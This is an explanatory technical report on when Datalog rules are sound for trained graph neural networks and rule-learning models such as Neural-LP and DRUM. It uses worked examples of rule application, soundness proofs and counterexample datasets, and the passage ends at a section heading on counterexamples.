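# Soundness of Datalog rules for a trained neural network

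## Datasets, Datalog rules and graph neural networks

Datalog is a logic language from the 1970s in which a program is a list of if-then rules that derive new facts from known ones. A trained neural network can also predict new facts from known ones, but the conditions under which it does so are encoded in learned numbers, which are much harder to read than rules. A rule is *sound* for a network if, on every possible set of facts, the network predicts everything that the rule derives. A sound rule therefore describes part of the network's behaviour, even on inputs that nobody has tried. Research on soundness mostly concerns graph neural networks, which compute over nodes and edges, and the facts usually come from knowledge graphs.

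### Knowledge graphs and their missing facts

*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a store of knowledge about the world in the form of a graph. Each node stands for an entity, such as a person or a city, and each edge for a relation between two entities. The phrase is older, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Amazon, LinkedIn, Uber and many other companies followed with their own. Other knowledge graphs are open, such as Wikidata, which volunteers maintain. It has over 100 million items, according to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023).

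Graphs of this kind are never complete. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, the entry for Marie Curie contains her Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry, and only one of her three citizenships. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) cites a finding by Google that 71% of the people in Freebase, another open knowledge graph, had no recorded place of birth. In most large knowledge graphs, a missing fact therefore counts as unknown, not false.

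Knowledge graph completion is the task of predicting a graph's missing facts from those present. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, illustrate it with the dancer Mikhail Baryshnikov. If the graph records that he was a student at the Vaganova Academy, a good model should infer that he is a person and that he lived in Russia. The first inference classifies an entity, and the second predicts a link between two entities. They proposed the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) for both tasks, and it became a common baseline. Graph neural networks are still widely used for completion, and Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks*, still list incompleteness among the field's technical challenges.

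### Facts and datasets

To compare a network with a rule one needs a common format for what goes in and what comes out. A *constant* is a name for an entity. A *predicate* is a name for a property or a relation: a unary predicate takes one constant and a binary predicate takes two. A *fact* is a predicate with constants in all its places, and a *dataset* is a finite set of facts. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, give a dataset of three facts about books:

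- Author(Dostoevsky, Crime and Punishment)
- Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot)
- Likes(Crime and Punishment)

Author is binary. Likes is unary because the dataset describes the tastes of one user, whom it leaves unnamed.

Here, a dataset is any finite set of facts, even an unrealistic one in which a novel is its own author. This is much broader than the usual meaning in machine learning, which is the data used to train or test a model.

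### Rules and one round of application

A Datalog rule has the form B1 ∧ ... ∧ Bn → H, where ∧ means "and". The conditions B1 to Bn make up the *body* and the conclusion H is the *head*. Each of them is an atom, which looks like a fact but may have variables where a fact has constants. The rule that Tena Cucala and colleagues apply to the books is

Author(x, y1) ∧ Author(x, y2) ∧ Likes(y1) → Recommend(y2)

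Under this rule, if x wrote both y1 and y2 and the user likes y1, the system recommends y2. They argue that such a rule, unlike a column of numbers, would explain why a system recommended *The Idiot*.

Applying a rule means trying *substitutions*, each of which assigns a constant to every variable of the rule and may assign the same constant to several variables. If a substitution turns every body atom into a fact in the dataset, the rule derives the corresponding head. The rule has three variables and the book dataset has three constants, so there are 27 substitutions to try, of which two succeed. Both assign Dostoevsky to x and *Crime and Punishment*, the only liked book, to y1. One assigns *The Idiot* to y2, so the rule derives Recommend(The Idiot). The other assigns *Crime and Punishment* to y2 as well, so the rule derives Recommend(Crime and Punishment), which recommends a book the user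 already knows.

The rule's writer probably didn't intend the second result, but the rule allows y1 and y2 to be the same book. Adding the *inequality* y1 ≠ y2 to the body prevents this, leaving only Recommend(The Idiot). Inequalities also let rules count in a limited way. For example, R(x, y1) ∧ R(x, y2) ∧ y1 ≠ y2 → A(x) applies only to constants that stand in relation R to at least two different things.

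For a rule r and a dataset D, T_r(D) is the set of facts that one round of application derives:

T_r(D) = { Hν : ν is a substitution of constants from D that puts every body atom in D and makes every inequality true }

Here Hν is the head after applying the substitution ν. For the book rule without the inequality, T_r(D) contains only Recommend(The Idiot) and Recommend(Crime and Punishment). It does not contain the three original facts, because the rule does not derive them.

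Datalog systems normally add the derived facts to the dataset and apply the rules again until nothing new appears. For example, with the rule R(x, y) ∧ A(y) → A(x) and the dataset R(a, b), R(b, c), A(c), the first round derives A(b), and the second round uses A(b) to derive A(a). The comparison with networks uses T_r(D) after the first round alone, because a single run of a network is also one pass from input to output.

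Some papers allow a head variable that occurs nowhere in the body, which can then stand for any constant in the dataset. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) excludes such rules, as textbook Datalog does, and the examples below follow that convention.

### A graph neural network, layer by layer

A graph neural network works on a graph in which every node carries a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each position in the vector is a *channel*. The edges come in several colours, one for each kind of relation. The network consists of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every node from the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, define layer ℓ by a formula that amounts to this:

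v_ℓ = σ( A_ℓ v_{ℓ−1} + Σ_c B_ℓ^c agg{ u_{ℓ−1} : u is a neighbour of v by an edge of colour c } + b_ℓ )

The calculation for a node v goes as follows.

1. Multiply the node's current vector by the matrix A. The entry of A in row i and column j is the weight that the old channel j has in the new channel i.
2. For each colour c, combine the vectors of the neighbours along edges of that colour into one vector, and multiply it by that colour's own matrix B.
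3. Add up these results and the bias b, a fixed vector that does not depend on the graph.
4. Apply the activation function σ to each channel. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves the others alone.

Training determines the entries of the matrices and the biases. (The matrix A is unrelated to a predicate A, which always has a constant or a variable after it.) After one layer, a node's vector depends on the node and its direct neighbours, and each further layer extends this range by one edge.

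Step 2 combines the neighbours' values by *aggregation*, separately for each channel. Max aggregation takes the largest of the neighbours' values, sum aggregation adds them, and mean aggregation divides the sum by the number of neighbours. Suppose a node has two neighbours with values 1 and 0 in some channel. Max and sum both give 1, and mean gives 0.5. If both values are 1, max and mean give 1 and sum gives 2. A node with no neighbours of a colour gets 0 from that colour.

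Which rules can be sound depends heavily on the aggregation a model uses, and the model's name does not always identify it. The R-GCN formula, for example, divides the sum over neighbours by a normalisation constant. If that constant is the number of neighbours, the R-GCN is a mean network. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) treats it this way and describes the mean as often the default choice in practice. Morris et al. (2024) instead set the constant to 1, which gives a sum network.

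The direction of an edge determines which node's vector influences the other's. In this report, R(a, b) makes b a neighbour of a, so a's new vector depends on b's old one. The layer formulas in the 2023 and 2024 papers follow this convention, but the literature is not consistent. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe messages that usually arrive along incoming edges, and one proof in the 2024 paper builds a graph that has the intended effect only if the edges run the other way. Swapping the two arguments of every binary predicate converts one convention into the other, so the choice does not affect any result.

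After the last layer, the vectors still contain arbitrary numbers, but a prediction has to be yes or no. Each channel therefore becomes 1 if its value is at least a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Morris and Horrocks remark that their theory of mean networks would be entirely different if the condition were "greater than t" instead.

### From facts to numbers and back

What remains is to turn a dataset into a graph with vectors, and the result back into a dataset. The most direct way is the *canonical encoding*:

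- Every constant in the dataset becomes a node.
- Every unary predicate has its own channel. A node has 1 in that channel if the dataset contains the corresponding fact about its constant, and 0 if it does not.
- Every binary predicate has its own colour. A fact R(a, b) becomes an edge of R's colour from a to b.

Decoding reverses these steps. The last layer has the same channels as the input, so a 1 in a node's Recommend channel becomes a Recommend fact about that node's constant. T_N(D) is the set of facts produced by encoding D, running network N on the encoding and decoding the output.

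In the book dataset, the first channel stands for Likes and the second for Recommend. *Crime and Punishment* starts with the vector (1, 0), and Dostoevsky and *The Idiot* start with (0, 0). An Author edge runs from Dostoevsky to each book, so the books are neighbours of Dostoevsky but have no neighbours themselves.

An invented example network has a single layer, sum aggregation, ReLU and a threshold of 0.5. Its matrix A leaves both channels unchanged. Its matrix B for Author has one nonzero entry, 0.8, which adds 0.8 times the sum of the neighbours' Likes values to the node's own Recommend value. The bias is 0 for Likes and −0.1 for Recommend.

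| Constant | Input vector | Sum over neighbours | After the layer | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostoevsky | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
| Crime and Punishment | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The Idiot | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Dostoevsky's value in the Recommend channel is 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is above the threshold. Each book's value is −0.1, which ReLU replaces with 0. So T_N(D) consists of the two Author facts, Likes(Crime and Punishment) and one new fact, Recommend(Dostoevsky). The network recommends Dostoevsky because the user likes one of his books. With mean aggregation and the same weights, his value would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3, and T_N(D) would not contain Recommend(Dostoevsky).

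The output contains the Likes fact only because the matrix A preserved it. If A were all zeros, the fact would be lost, so a network need not return the unary facts it started from. The layers change vectors but not edges, so under the canonical encoding the binary facts in T_N(D) are exactly those in D. To predict new links, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022) used an encoding with extra nodes for pairs of constants. In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) instead scored pairs of node vectors.

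T_N is defined for every dataset of any size over the network's predicates. The rows and columns of the matrices correspond to channels, not constants, so the trained network also runs on books and authors that were absent from its training data. Renaming the constants in a dataset renames them in the output and changes nothing else.

The one-layer network does not derive Recommend(The Idiot), and more layers alone would not help much. *The Idiot* has no outgoing edges and its vector starts with zeros, so no information from the rest of the dataset reaches it. A network could recommend it only by recommending every constant that has no outgoing edges and starts with zeros. A remedy is to add each relation in the reverse direction too, which *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) describes as common practice. In the example, this adds WrittenBy(Crime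 and Punishment, Dostoevsky) and WrittenBy(The Idiot, Dostoevsky), which make Dostoevsky a neighbour of both books.

In a two-layer version of the network, the first layer ignores the WrittenBy edges and works as before. The second layer keeps each node's own vector and adds the Recommend value of its WrittenBy neighbours to its Recommend channel. The threshold now comes after the second layer, so Dostoevsky's 0.7 reaches the books unchanged. *The Idiot* ends with (0, 0.7) and *Crime and Punishment* with (1, 0.7). The network therefore predicts Recommend for both books, as the rule does, but also for Dostoevsky, which the rule does not.

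## What it means for a rule to be sound for a network

On the book dataset, the two-layer network predicts everything that the book rule derives. It also makes a prediction about Dostoevsky that the rule does not derive, which soundness allows. A rule is sound for a network if, on every dataset, the network predicts everything that the rule derives.

### The definition

A rule and a network arrive at a fact in different ways. The rule needs one match between its body and the dataset, and a second match changes nothing. The network compares a number with a threshold, and many facts around the node may add to that number or reduce it. Both produce a set of facts, however, and the definition of soundness compares only these sets. A rule r is sound for a network N if

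T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every dataset D,

where ⊆ means that every member of the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. Equivalently, for every dataset D and every substitution ν that makes the body true in D, the network predicts Hν on D. The rule needs only one successful substitution to derive a fact, but the network has to match the result of every successful substitution, including those that assign one constant to several variables.

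The datasets vary, but the network's weights and threshold stay fixed. Raising the threshold after training can make a sound rule unsound.

The book rule shows why the words "every dataset" matter. The two-layer network needs WrittenBy facts to carry information from an author to a book. If the encoding automatically adds one for each Author fact, the rule is sound. Whenever x wrote a liked book, the first layer gives x a Recommend value of at least 0.7, and further facts cannot lower this value because no weight is negative. Every book y2 by x has x as a WrittenBy neighbour, so y2 ends with a value of at least 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5.

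Now suppose that WrittenBy is an ordinary predicate, whose facts the network receives only if the input contains them. The dataset of the three original facts about Dostoevsky then has no WrittenBy facts, and the network does not predict Recommend(The Idiot) from it. The rule is therefore unsound, although the weights have not changed. The rule becomes sound for this version if WrittenBy(y2, x) replaces Author(x, y2) in its body.

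A *program* α is a finite set of rules, and T_α(D) contains everything that these rules derive from D in one round. The program is sound if T_α(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every D. This holds exactly when each of its rules is sound.

### Completeness and equivalence

A program α is *complete* for N if the reverse inclusion, T_N(D) ⊆ T_α(D), holds for every dataset D, and it is *equivalent* to N if it is both sound and complete. The network predicts every fact that a sound program derives, so a sound program gives a lower bound on the network's predictions. A complete program gives an upper bound because it derives every fact the network predicts.

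Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give an example in which a single rule can do both. They study DRUM, a model that learns rules by multiplying matrices and is not a graph neural network. Their small DRUM model predicts diagnose(x, y) if x has been in contact with at least two people who have the diagnosis y. Each such person adds 1 to the score, and the score must exceed 1.5. The following rule is equivalent to this model:

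contact(x, z1) ∧ diagnose(z1, y) ∧ contact(x, z2) ∧ diagnose(z2, y) ∧ z1 ≠ z2 → diagnose(x, y)

Without the inequality, the rule is still complete but no longer sound. A substitution can assign the same person to z1 and z2, so the rule derives a diagnosis from only one contact, which the model does not.

Sound rules may account for very few of a model's predictions. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik extracted sound rules from trained models of Neural-LP, an older rule learner. On test data from Freebase and from NELL, a knowledge base gathered from the web, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the models predicted. On data from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, the share was typically between 5% and 30%. Better extraction could not always recover the remaining predictions, because some Neural-LP models have no equivalent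 Datalog program.

### Truth, accuracy and confidence

In logic, a sound rule of inference derives only true conclusions from true premises. Soundness for a network is judged against the network's output instead of the truth. The rule Novel(x) → Book(x) is true, for example, but it is unsound for a network that never predicts Book. A false rule is sound for a network that has learned it thoroughly enough, and Morris and Horrocks found absurd rules that were sound for trained networks.

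High accuracy on a test set does not imply soundness either. For example, an invented one-layer network with sum aggregation could compute the new value of channel B as the node's own A value minus 0.1 for every R-neighbour that has A, and predict B when the result is at least 0.5. A node with A and five such neighbours gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, just enough to predict B. With six it gets 0.4, so the network does not predict B. If no entity in the test data has more than five such neighbours, the network predicts every fact that the rule A(x) → B(x) derives from that data, and the test does not reveal that the rule is unsound. Morris and colleagues (2024) trained networks with near-perfect accuracy for which no rule is sound.

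Rule mining, the search for rules that fit a knowledge graph, has its own measures of rule quality. Hogan and colleagues define a rule's *support* as the number of its conclusions that count as true, and its *confidence* as the proportion that do. *Improving rule mining via embedding-based link prediction* (2024) explains that the result depends on how one treats missing facts.

The rule BornIn(x, y) → CitizenOf(x, y) can be scored on an invented graph that records a country of birth for ten people. Six are recorded as citizens of that country, one is recorded only as a citizen of a different country, and three have no recorded citizenship. Standard confidence treats every missing fact as false, which gives 6/10. The partial completeness assumption instead treats a missing citizenship as false only if the graph records some other citizenship for the same person. This excludes the three people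 with no recorded citizenship, so the confidence rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

Neither calculation involves a network, so a rule's confidence, whether 10% or 100%, does not establish whether the rule is sound for a network trained on the same graph.

Confidence can also mean a score calculated from a model's own weights, which is more closely connected to soundness. Neural-LP scores each candidate rule by multiplying the weights for its body atoms, and the extraction procedure keeps the rules whose score exceeds a cut-off γ. The model predicts a fact when the fact's value exceeds a threshold β. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that all extracted rules are sound if γ is at least β. One match of such a rule raises the value of the fact it derives above β, and nothing else in the model can lower that value because the weights are non-negative.

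The guarantee fails with a smaller γ. In the paper's counterexample, β is 0.5 and a rule of the form S(x, y) → R(x, y) has a score of exactly 0.5, so the procedure keeps the rule for any γ below 0.5. The rule derives R(a, a) from the single fact S(a, a). The model gives R(a, a) the value 0.5, which does not exceed β, so it predicts nothing.

### Soundness and logical consequence

The rule A(x) → A(x) is a tautology, but it is sound only for networks that return every A fact they receive, and a network may lose some of those facts.

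Under the canonical encoding, every network preserves binary facts, so R(x, y) → R(x, y) is sound for all networks. A(x) → A(x) is not always sound, because T_N(D) contains only the facts that decoding produces. It would always be sound if the output were defined as the input plus the predictions.

Sound rules also do not always combine into sound rules. In ordinary logic, A(x) → B(x) and B(x) → C(x) together imply A(x) → C(x). One counterexample for networks has a single layer with channels A, B and C, ReLU, zero biases, a threshold of 0.5 and no influence from neighbours. Its matrix copies the input value of A into B and the input value of B into C, and sets A to 0. Both A(x) → B(x) and B(x) → C(x) are sound, because an input of 1 in the first channel always gives an output of 1 in the second. The table shows the results of running the network repeatedly, starting from the dataset A(a)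 and using each output as the next input.

| Runs of the network | Values of A, B and C at a | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | A(a) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | B(a) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | C(a) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | none |

The network predicts B(a) in its first run and C(a) only in its second. Soundness concerns a single run, so the rule A(x) → C(x) is unsound.

The same limit applies to rules that use the same predicate in both body and head. The rule R(x, y) ∧ Reach(y) → Reach(x) is sound for a one-layer network that adds the neighbours' Reach values to a node's own. If Reach holds only at the far end of a chain of ten edges, each run extends it by one edge, so it takes ten runs to get to the start. Tena Cucala and colleagues (2023) make the general point that such networks can contain recursive-looking rules but cannot express recursive properties such as reachability.

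### Applying the rules and the network repeatedly

Although sound rules do not chain within one run, they keep pace with the network over many. Let T^k stand for k applications of T, each to the output of the one before. Morris and colleagues (2024) prove that if a program α is sound for N, then

T_α^k(D) ⊆ T_N^k(D) for every dataset D and every k ≥ 1.

For k = 1, this is the definition of soundness. For k > 1, let P be the result of k − 1 rounds of the rules and Q the result of k − 1 runs of the network, and assume by induction that P ⊆ Q. The proof then takes two steps.

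1. T_α(P) ⊆ T_α(Q). Rule application is monotonic: a substitution that finds its body atoms in P also finds them in the larger set Q, and whether an inequality is true depends only on the substitution.
2. T_α(Q) ⊆ T_N(Q). This is the soundness of α, applied to the dataset Q.

Together they give T_α(P) ⊆ T_N(Q), which is the claim for k.

The second step requires soundness on Q, a dataset that the network produced and that may look nothing like real data, so agreement on realistic datasets alone would not be enough for the proof. The proposition also covers non-monotonic networks, which can withdraw predictions when their input grows, because the proof does not involve comparing the network's output on P with its output on Q.

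The same proof works if both the rules and the network keep their old facts in each round, as Datalog systems normally do, with D ∪ T(D) in place of T(D). In the example with A, B and C, both then have A(a), B(a) and C(a) after two rounds. So if a sound program runs until it derives nothing new, a network that accumulates its predictions over the same number of rounds will also have every fact in the result.

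### Rules that are sound for trivial reasons

A network that predicts every unary fact about every constant makes all rules with unary heads sound, whatever their bodies. Such a network is easy to build by accident because ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the last layer uses ReLU and the threshold is 0, every channel of every node reaches the threshold regardless of the weights. Morris and colleagues (2024) exclude networks of this kind from their theorem on when no rule is sound. On a classification test with equal numbers of true and false facts, the network would have an accuracy of 50%.

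If a network never predicts a unary fact, no rule with a unary head is sound for it, because every such rule derives a unary fact on some dataset. The empty program is sound for every network because it derives nothing. A set of rules can therefore be sound for a network while describing little of its behaviour.

Adding conditions, including inequalities, to the body of a sound rule produces another sound rule. For example, if A(x) → B(x) is sound, so is A(x) ∧ R(x, y) → B(x). Every substitution that makes the longer body true also makes the shorter one true, so the longer rule can only derive facts that the shorter one derives. It follows that removing conditions from the body of an unsound rule cannot make it sound.

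Morris and Horrocks say that a rule s *subsumes* a rule r if T_r(D) ⊆ T_s(D) for every D. If s is sound, so is every rule it subsumes. Subsumption is stricter than logical implication, under which every rule implies the tautology A(x) → A(x).

Counts of sound rules can therefore be misleading. On one WordNet benchmark, networks that Morris and colleagues (2024) trained with non-negative weights had 31 sound rules with one body atom and 3,095 with two. Each of the 31 stays sound when any second atom is added to its body, so many of the 3,095 must be longer versions of the same rules. For this reason, Morris and Horrocks leave a rule out of their counts if a shorter sound rule subsumes it.

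### From "captures" to "sound"

Research on graph neural networks used this definition before it adopted the word "sound". In their 2022 paper on explainable networks, Tena Cucala and colleagues wrote that a transformation of datasets *captures* a rule if its output always contains what the rule derives, so "N captures r" means the same as "r is sound for N". The 2023 paper on max-sum networks also used "captures". *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, also from 2022, already used "sound" and "complete" for Neural-LP, and "faithful" for a program that is both. Wang and colleagues then used the same terms for DRUM. From 2024 onwards, Morris and colleagues used "sound" for graph neural networks, and "equivalent" where the rule-learning papers use "faithful".

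Morris and Horrocks later applied the definition to rules in first-order logic, whose bodies can express conditions such as "all neighbours have A". The inclusion is the same, but adding a fact can now make a rule's body false. Step 1 of the k-round proof fails for rules where this can happen.

The demand for soundness began as a criticism of earlier work on rule extraction. According to *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, researchers often claimed without justification that the extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model, and usually judged the rules by reading them. But a rule can look sensible and still derive facts that the model does not predict. Tena Cucala and colleagues therefore treat soundness as the minimum requirement for extracted rules, and equivalence as the ideal.

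The papers have similar practical motives. A Datalog engine can produce a readable proof of each fact it derives, and Tena Cucala and colleagues hope that such proofs will help people trust a system's predictions and check them against norms and fairness standards, possibly in credit applications. Wang and colleagues cite safety-critical settings and legal duties to explain decisions, where rules that only roughly match the model are not good enough.

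Their medical example shows what can go wrong. The dataset records that Alice has a fever, that fever can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and that Alice has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A model predicts flu for Alice. One candidate explanation is the rule

hasSymptom(x, z) ∧ indicativeOf(z, y) → diagnose(x, y)

The rule is unsound because it derives tuberculosis as well as flu, and the model does not predict tuberculosis. A doctor who relied on it would misjudge how the model treats any patient with a fever. A better candidate rule also requires contact with someone who has the same diagnosis. On this dataset, it derives flu but not tuberculosis for Alice. If this second rule is sound, the doctor can be certain that the model will suggest flu for any other patient who meets its conditions, whatever else the data contains about that patient.

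## How a single dataset shows that a rule is unsound

The five facts about Alice and Bob are enough to show that the fever rule is unsound. A sound rule has to hold on every dataset, and the fever rule fails on this one, so the model's predictions for other patients cannot make it sound.

### What a refutation contains

Negating the definition of soundness turns "every dataset" into "some dataset". A rule r with head H is unsound for a network N exactly when there are a dataset D and a substitution ν such that

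- ν turns every body atom of r into a fact in D,
- ν makes every inequality in the body true, and
- Hν is not in T_N(D).

D is then a *counterexample dataset*. To refute a rule, one has to write down D and ν, and nothing else. For the fever rule, D is the five facts, and ν assigns Alice to x, fever to z and tuberculosis to y. Anyone who can run the network can check the refutation:

1. Apply ν to the body and look up each resulting fact in D.
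2. Check the inequalities.
3. Run the network once on D and see whether Hν is among its predictions.

A rule is unsound if a dataset satisfies its body under some substitution ν but the network does not predict its head under ν. Stating ν along with the dataset saves the checker from searching for it. A rule with six variables has 10¹² possible substitutions on a dataset with 100 constants, and as few as one of them may show that the rule is unsound. The check doesn't require access to the weights, so people who can only send inputs to the network and read its predictions can still refute a claim that a rule is sound.

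Computers round numbers, so a value that should equal the threshold can come out slightly below it. A counterexample is therefore more convincing if the value falls well below the threshold.

### An example with three datasets

An invented network has one layer with sum aggregation, a threshold of 0.5 and the following value in channel U:

U(v) = ReLU( A(v) − 0.4k )

Here A(v) is 1 if the dataset contains the fact A about v's constant and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of v's R-neighbours that have B. In the general layer formula, A has weight 1 in the new channel U, a neighbour's B has weight −0.4, and the bias is 0. The candidate rule is A(x) → U(x).

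| Dataset | k at a | Value of U at a | Network predicts U(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(a) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| A(a), R(a, b1), B(b1) | 1 | 0.6 | yes |
| A(a), R(a, b1), B(b1), R(a, b2), B(b2) | 2 | 0.2 | no |

The rule derives U(a) on all three datasets, because each contains A(a). On the dataset with five facts, the network's value for U(a) is 0.2, well below the threshold, so this dataset is a counterexample to the rule, with a substituted for x. One counterexample makes the rule unsound, even though the network also derives U(a) on the two smaller datasets.

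This counterexample works only because the network adds up the contributions of a node's neighbours. With max aggregation and the same weights, the largest B value among the neighbours, which is at most 1, would replace k. The value of U at a node with A would then never drop below 0.6, so the rule would be sound. The same holds for mean aggregation.

### Why agreement is not proof

Test data can miss a counterexample, as with the earlier network that stopped predicting B at the sixth neighbour, and a weight closer to 0 makes this more likely. If the weight is −0.0005 instead of −0.4, the network predicts U at a node with A until the node has more than 1,000 R-neighbours with B. On datasets where no constant has that many, a tester could not tell this network from one with a weight of 0, for which the rule is sound.

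The same construction works for any finite collection of datasets if the weight is small enough. So checking that a rule holds on finitely many datasets cannot prove it sound unless one also knows something about the network. If the network is monotonic, meaning it never withdraws a prediction when facts are added, finitely many well-chosen datasets are enough to prove soundness.

Errors of this kind also occur in trained networks. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained small networks, which they call circuits, on questions about families and graphs. One task was to decide whether an object in a directed graph has exactly one outgoing edge. Some of the objects were red, but colour was irrelevant. One circuit made no mistakes on its validation data or on its 628 test graphs, some of which had 500 objects. When they translated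 the circuit into a logical formula, they found that it unnecessarily required the graph to contain at least one object that was not red.

They used the formula to design a test graph of ten red objects with a single edge, from object 0 to object 1. Object 0 has exactly one outgoing edge, but the circuit answers no for it. A circuit for "exactly two outgoing edges" had the same flaw. More test graphs like the earlier ones might never have revealed the error. Plain Datalog cannot express "exactly one", but the refutation works the same way as for a Datalog rule.

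### Too few facts, or too many

The *body dataset* of a rule consists of its body atoms, with constants in place of the variables. For A(x) → U(x), it is the single fact A(a), and the example network derives U(a) from it, as the rule requires. The rule fails only after four added facts lower the value of U.

When WrittenBy is an ordinary predicate, the book rule fails in the opposite way. The three original facts about Dostoevsky are a body dataset of the rule, but the two-layer network does not produce the recommendation from them. It does so once the dataset also contains WrittenBy(The Idiot, Dostoevsky).

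Body datasets are the natural place to start looking for a counterexample because they are small and few. A rule with several variables has more than one body dataset, since a substitution may assign the same constant to different variables. One should try them all, because a rule may fail on only some of them. For example, the contact rule for DRUM, without its inequality, fails only when z1 and z2 are the same person.

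If a network fails to derive the rule's head from any body dataset, the rule is unsound. This is the easy half of a proof by Morris and colleagues (2024), and it holds whatever the network's weights. Passing on every body dataset proves the rule sound only if adding facts cannot undo the prediction. Otherwise, larger datasets must also be checked, with no obvious point at which to stop. For some predicates of networks with negative weights, a procedure can extend the body dataset of any rule into a counterexample.

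### What a counterexample leaves open

A counterexample to one rule also refutes every rule that subsumes it, but narrower rules may still be sound, as the contact rule is with its inequality. For the 0.4k network, however, no extra Datalog condition would make A(x) → U(x) sound. The network predicts U(a) exactly when A(a) is present and at most one R-neighbour of a has B. A Datalog body can require facts to be present but not absent, so adding two more neighbours with B to any dataset that satisfies the body makes the rule fail.

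A counterexample also doesn't show how often the rule fails. For this reason, Ghosh (2026), in *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting*, considers it too rigid to require that a property hold in all graphs. His example is a network that recommends people. It is unlikely to recommend everyone who has at least three violinist friends, but if it recommends such people in most cases, the rule is still a probable explanation. He therefore asks what proportion of all graphs with n nodes satisfy the implication.

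One can work this out for the 0.4k network. In a graph chosen uniformly at random, every possible edge and every possible label is present with probability 1/2. Each node, including a itself, is then an R-neighbour of a with label B with probability 1/4. Given A(a), the rule fails if there are at least two such neighbours:

| Nodes in the graph | Probability that the rule fails at a, given A(a) |
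|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 10 | 76% |
| very many | close to 100% |

These figures depend heavily on the distribution. In a uniformly random graph, a typical node has edges to half of the other nodes, unlike in a knowledge graph. If entities in the real data rarely have more than one neighbour with B, the rule will rarely fail there. It is a separate question whether a counterexample matters if no real dataset resembles it.

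Exact proportions are also hard to compute. Ghosh proves that counting the graphs of a given size that satisfy a formula is #P-complete when the size is written in unary, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a propositional formula. His results cover networks whose activation function replaces negative values with 0 and caps values at 1. U never exceeds 1 in the example, so the cap would not change the result. He also estimates proportions by sampling random graphs.

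### How Neural-LP and DRUM score a fact

The best-documented refutations concern Neural-LP and DRUM, two models whose whole purpose is to learn rules. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural-LP. Small changes in its weights lead to small changes in its output, so gradient descent can train it like any neural network, and afterwards one can read rules off the weights. The rules are chains that lead from one variable of the head to the other. This is one that the model learned from Freebase:

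nationality(x, z) ∧ contains(z, y) → marriage_location(x, y)

Neural-LP represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every constant. An entry is 1 if the corresponding fact is in the dataset and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrices for nationality and contains gives, for each x and y, the number of constants z that connect them. The value of a fact H(a, b) amounts to

value of H(a, b) = Σ_r confidence(r) × (number of ways to match the body of r between a and b),

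where the sum covers all chains up to a maximum length with H in the head.

The confidence of a chain is a product of learned weights. At every step the model spreads a total weight of 1 over the relations that could come next. It spreads another total weight of 1 over the results of earlier steps, which allows shorter chains. Extraction follows the same steps:

1. Begin with an empty body and a confidence of 1.
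2. At each step, extend every partial chain by every relation, and multiply its confidence by the weights involved.
3. At the end, list the finished chains with their confidences and keep those above the cut-off γ.

The marriage rule had the highest confidence of all the rules for its head. Read literally, it means that people marry in every place in their country. This did little harm in the original experiments, because Yang and colleagues used the values only to rank candidate answers, and it makes sense to rank places in the right country above places elsewhere. It becomes a problem when one treats the list as Datalog rules that derive facts. Yang and colleagues also describe the score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply an answer, which would count each rule once, but their matrix computation counts each rule once for every path.

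Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, raised a different objection: Neural-LP mixes up different rules because it assigns weights to relations at particular steps. Suppose the model should learn the bodies P(x, z) ∧ Q(z, y) and S(x, z) ∧ T(z, y). It can give P and S a weight of 0.5 each at one step, and Q and T a weight of 0.5 each at the other. Both bodies then have a confidence of 0.25, but so do the unwanted bodies P(x, z) ∧ T(z, y) and S(x, z) ∧ Q(z, y).

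DRUM avoids this by summing several sub-models with separate weights, so one can specialise in P and Q and another in S and T. Sadeghian and colleagues proved that, with enough sub-models, DRUM can represent any set of chain rules with any confidences, without adding unwanted rules. DRUM also lets a chain follow relations backwards. A rule's confidence is the sum of its confidences in the sub-models, and extraction otherwise works much as before.

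The unwanted rules are "incorrect" in that they misdescribe the data, but they can still be sound for the model. If 0.25 exceeds the prediction threshold, Neural-LP predicts everything that P(x, z) ∧ T(z, y) → H(x, y) derives, even when the result makes no sense.

### Counterexamples for both models

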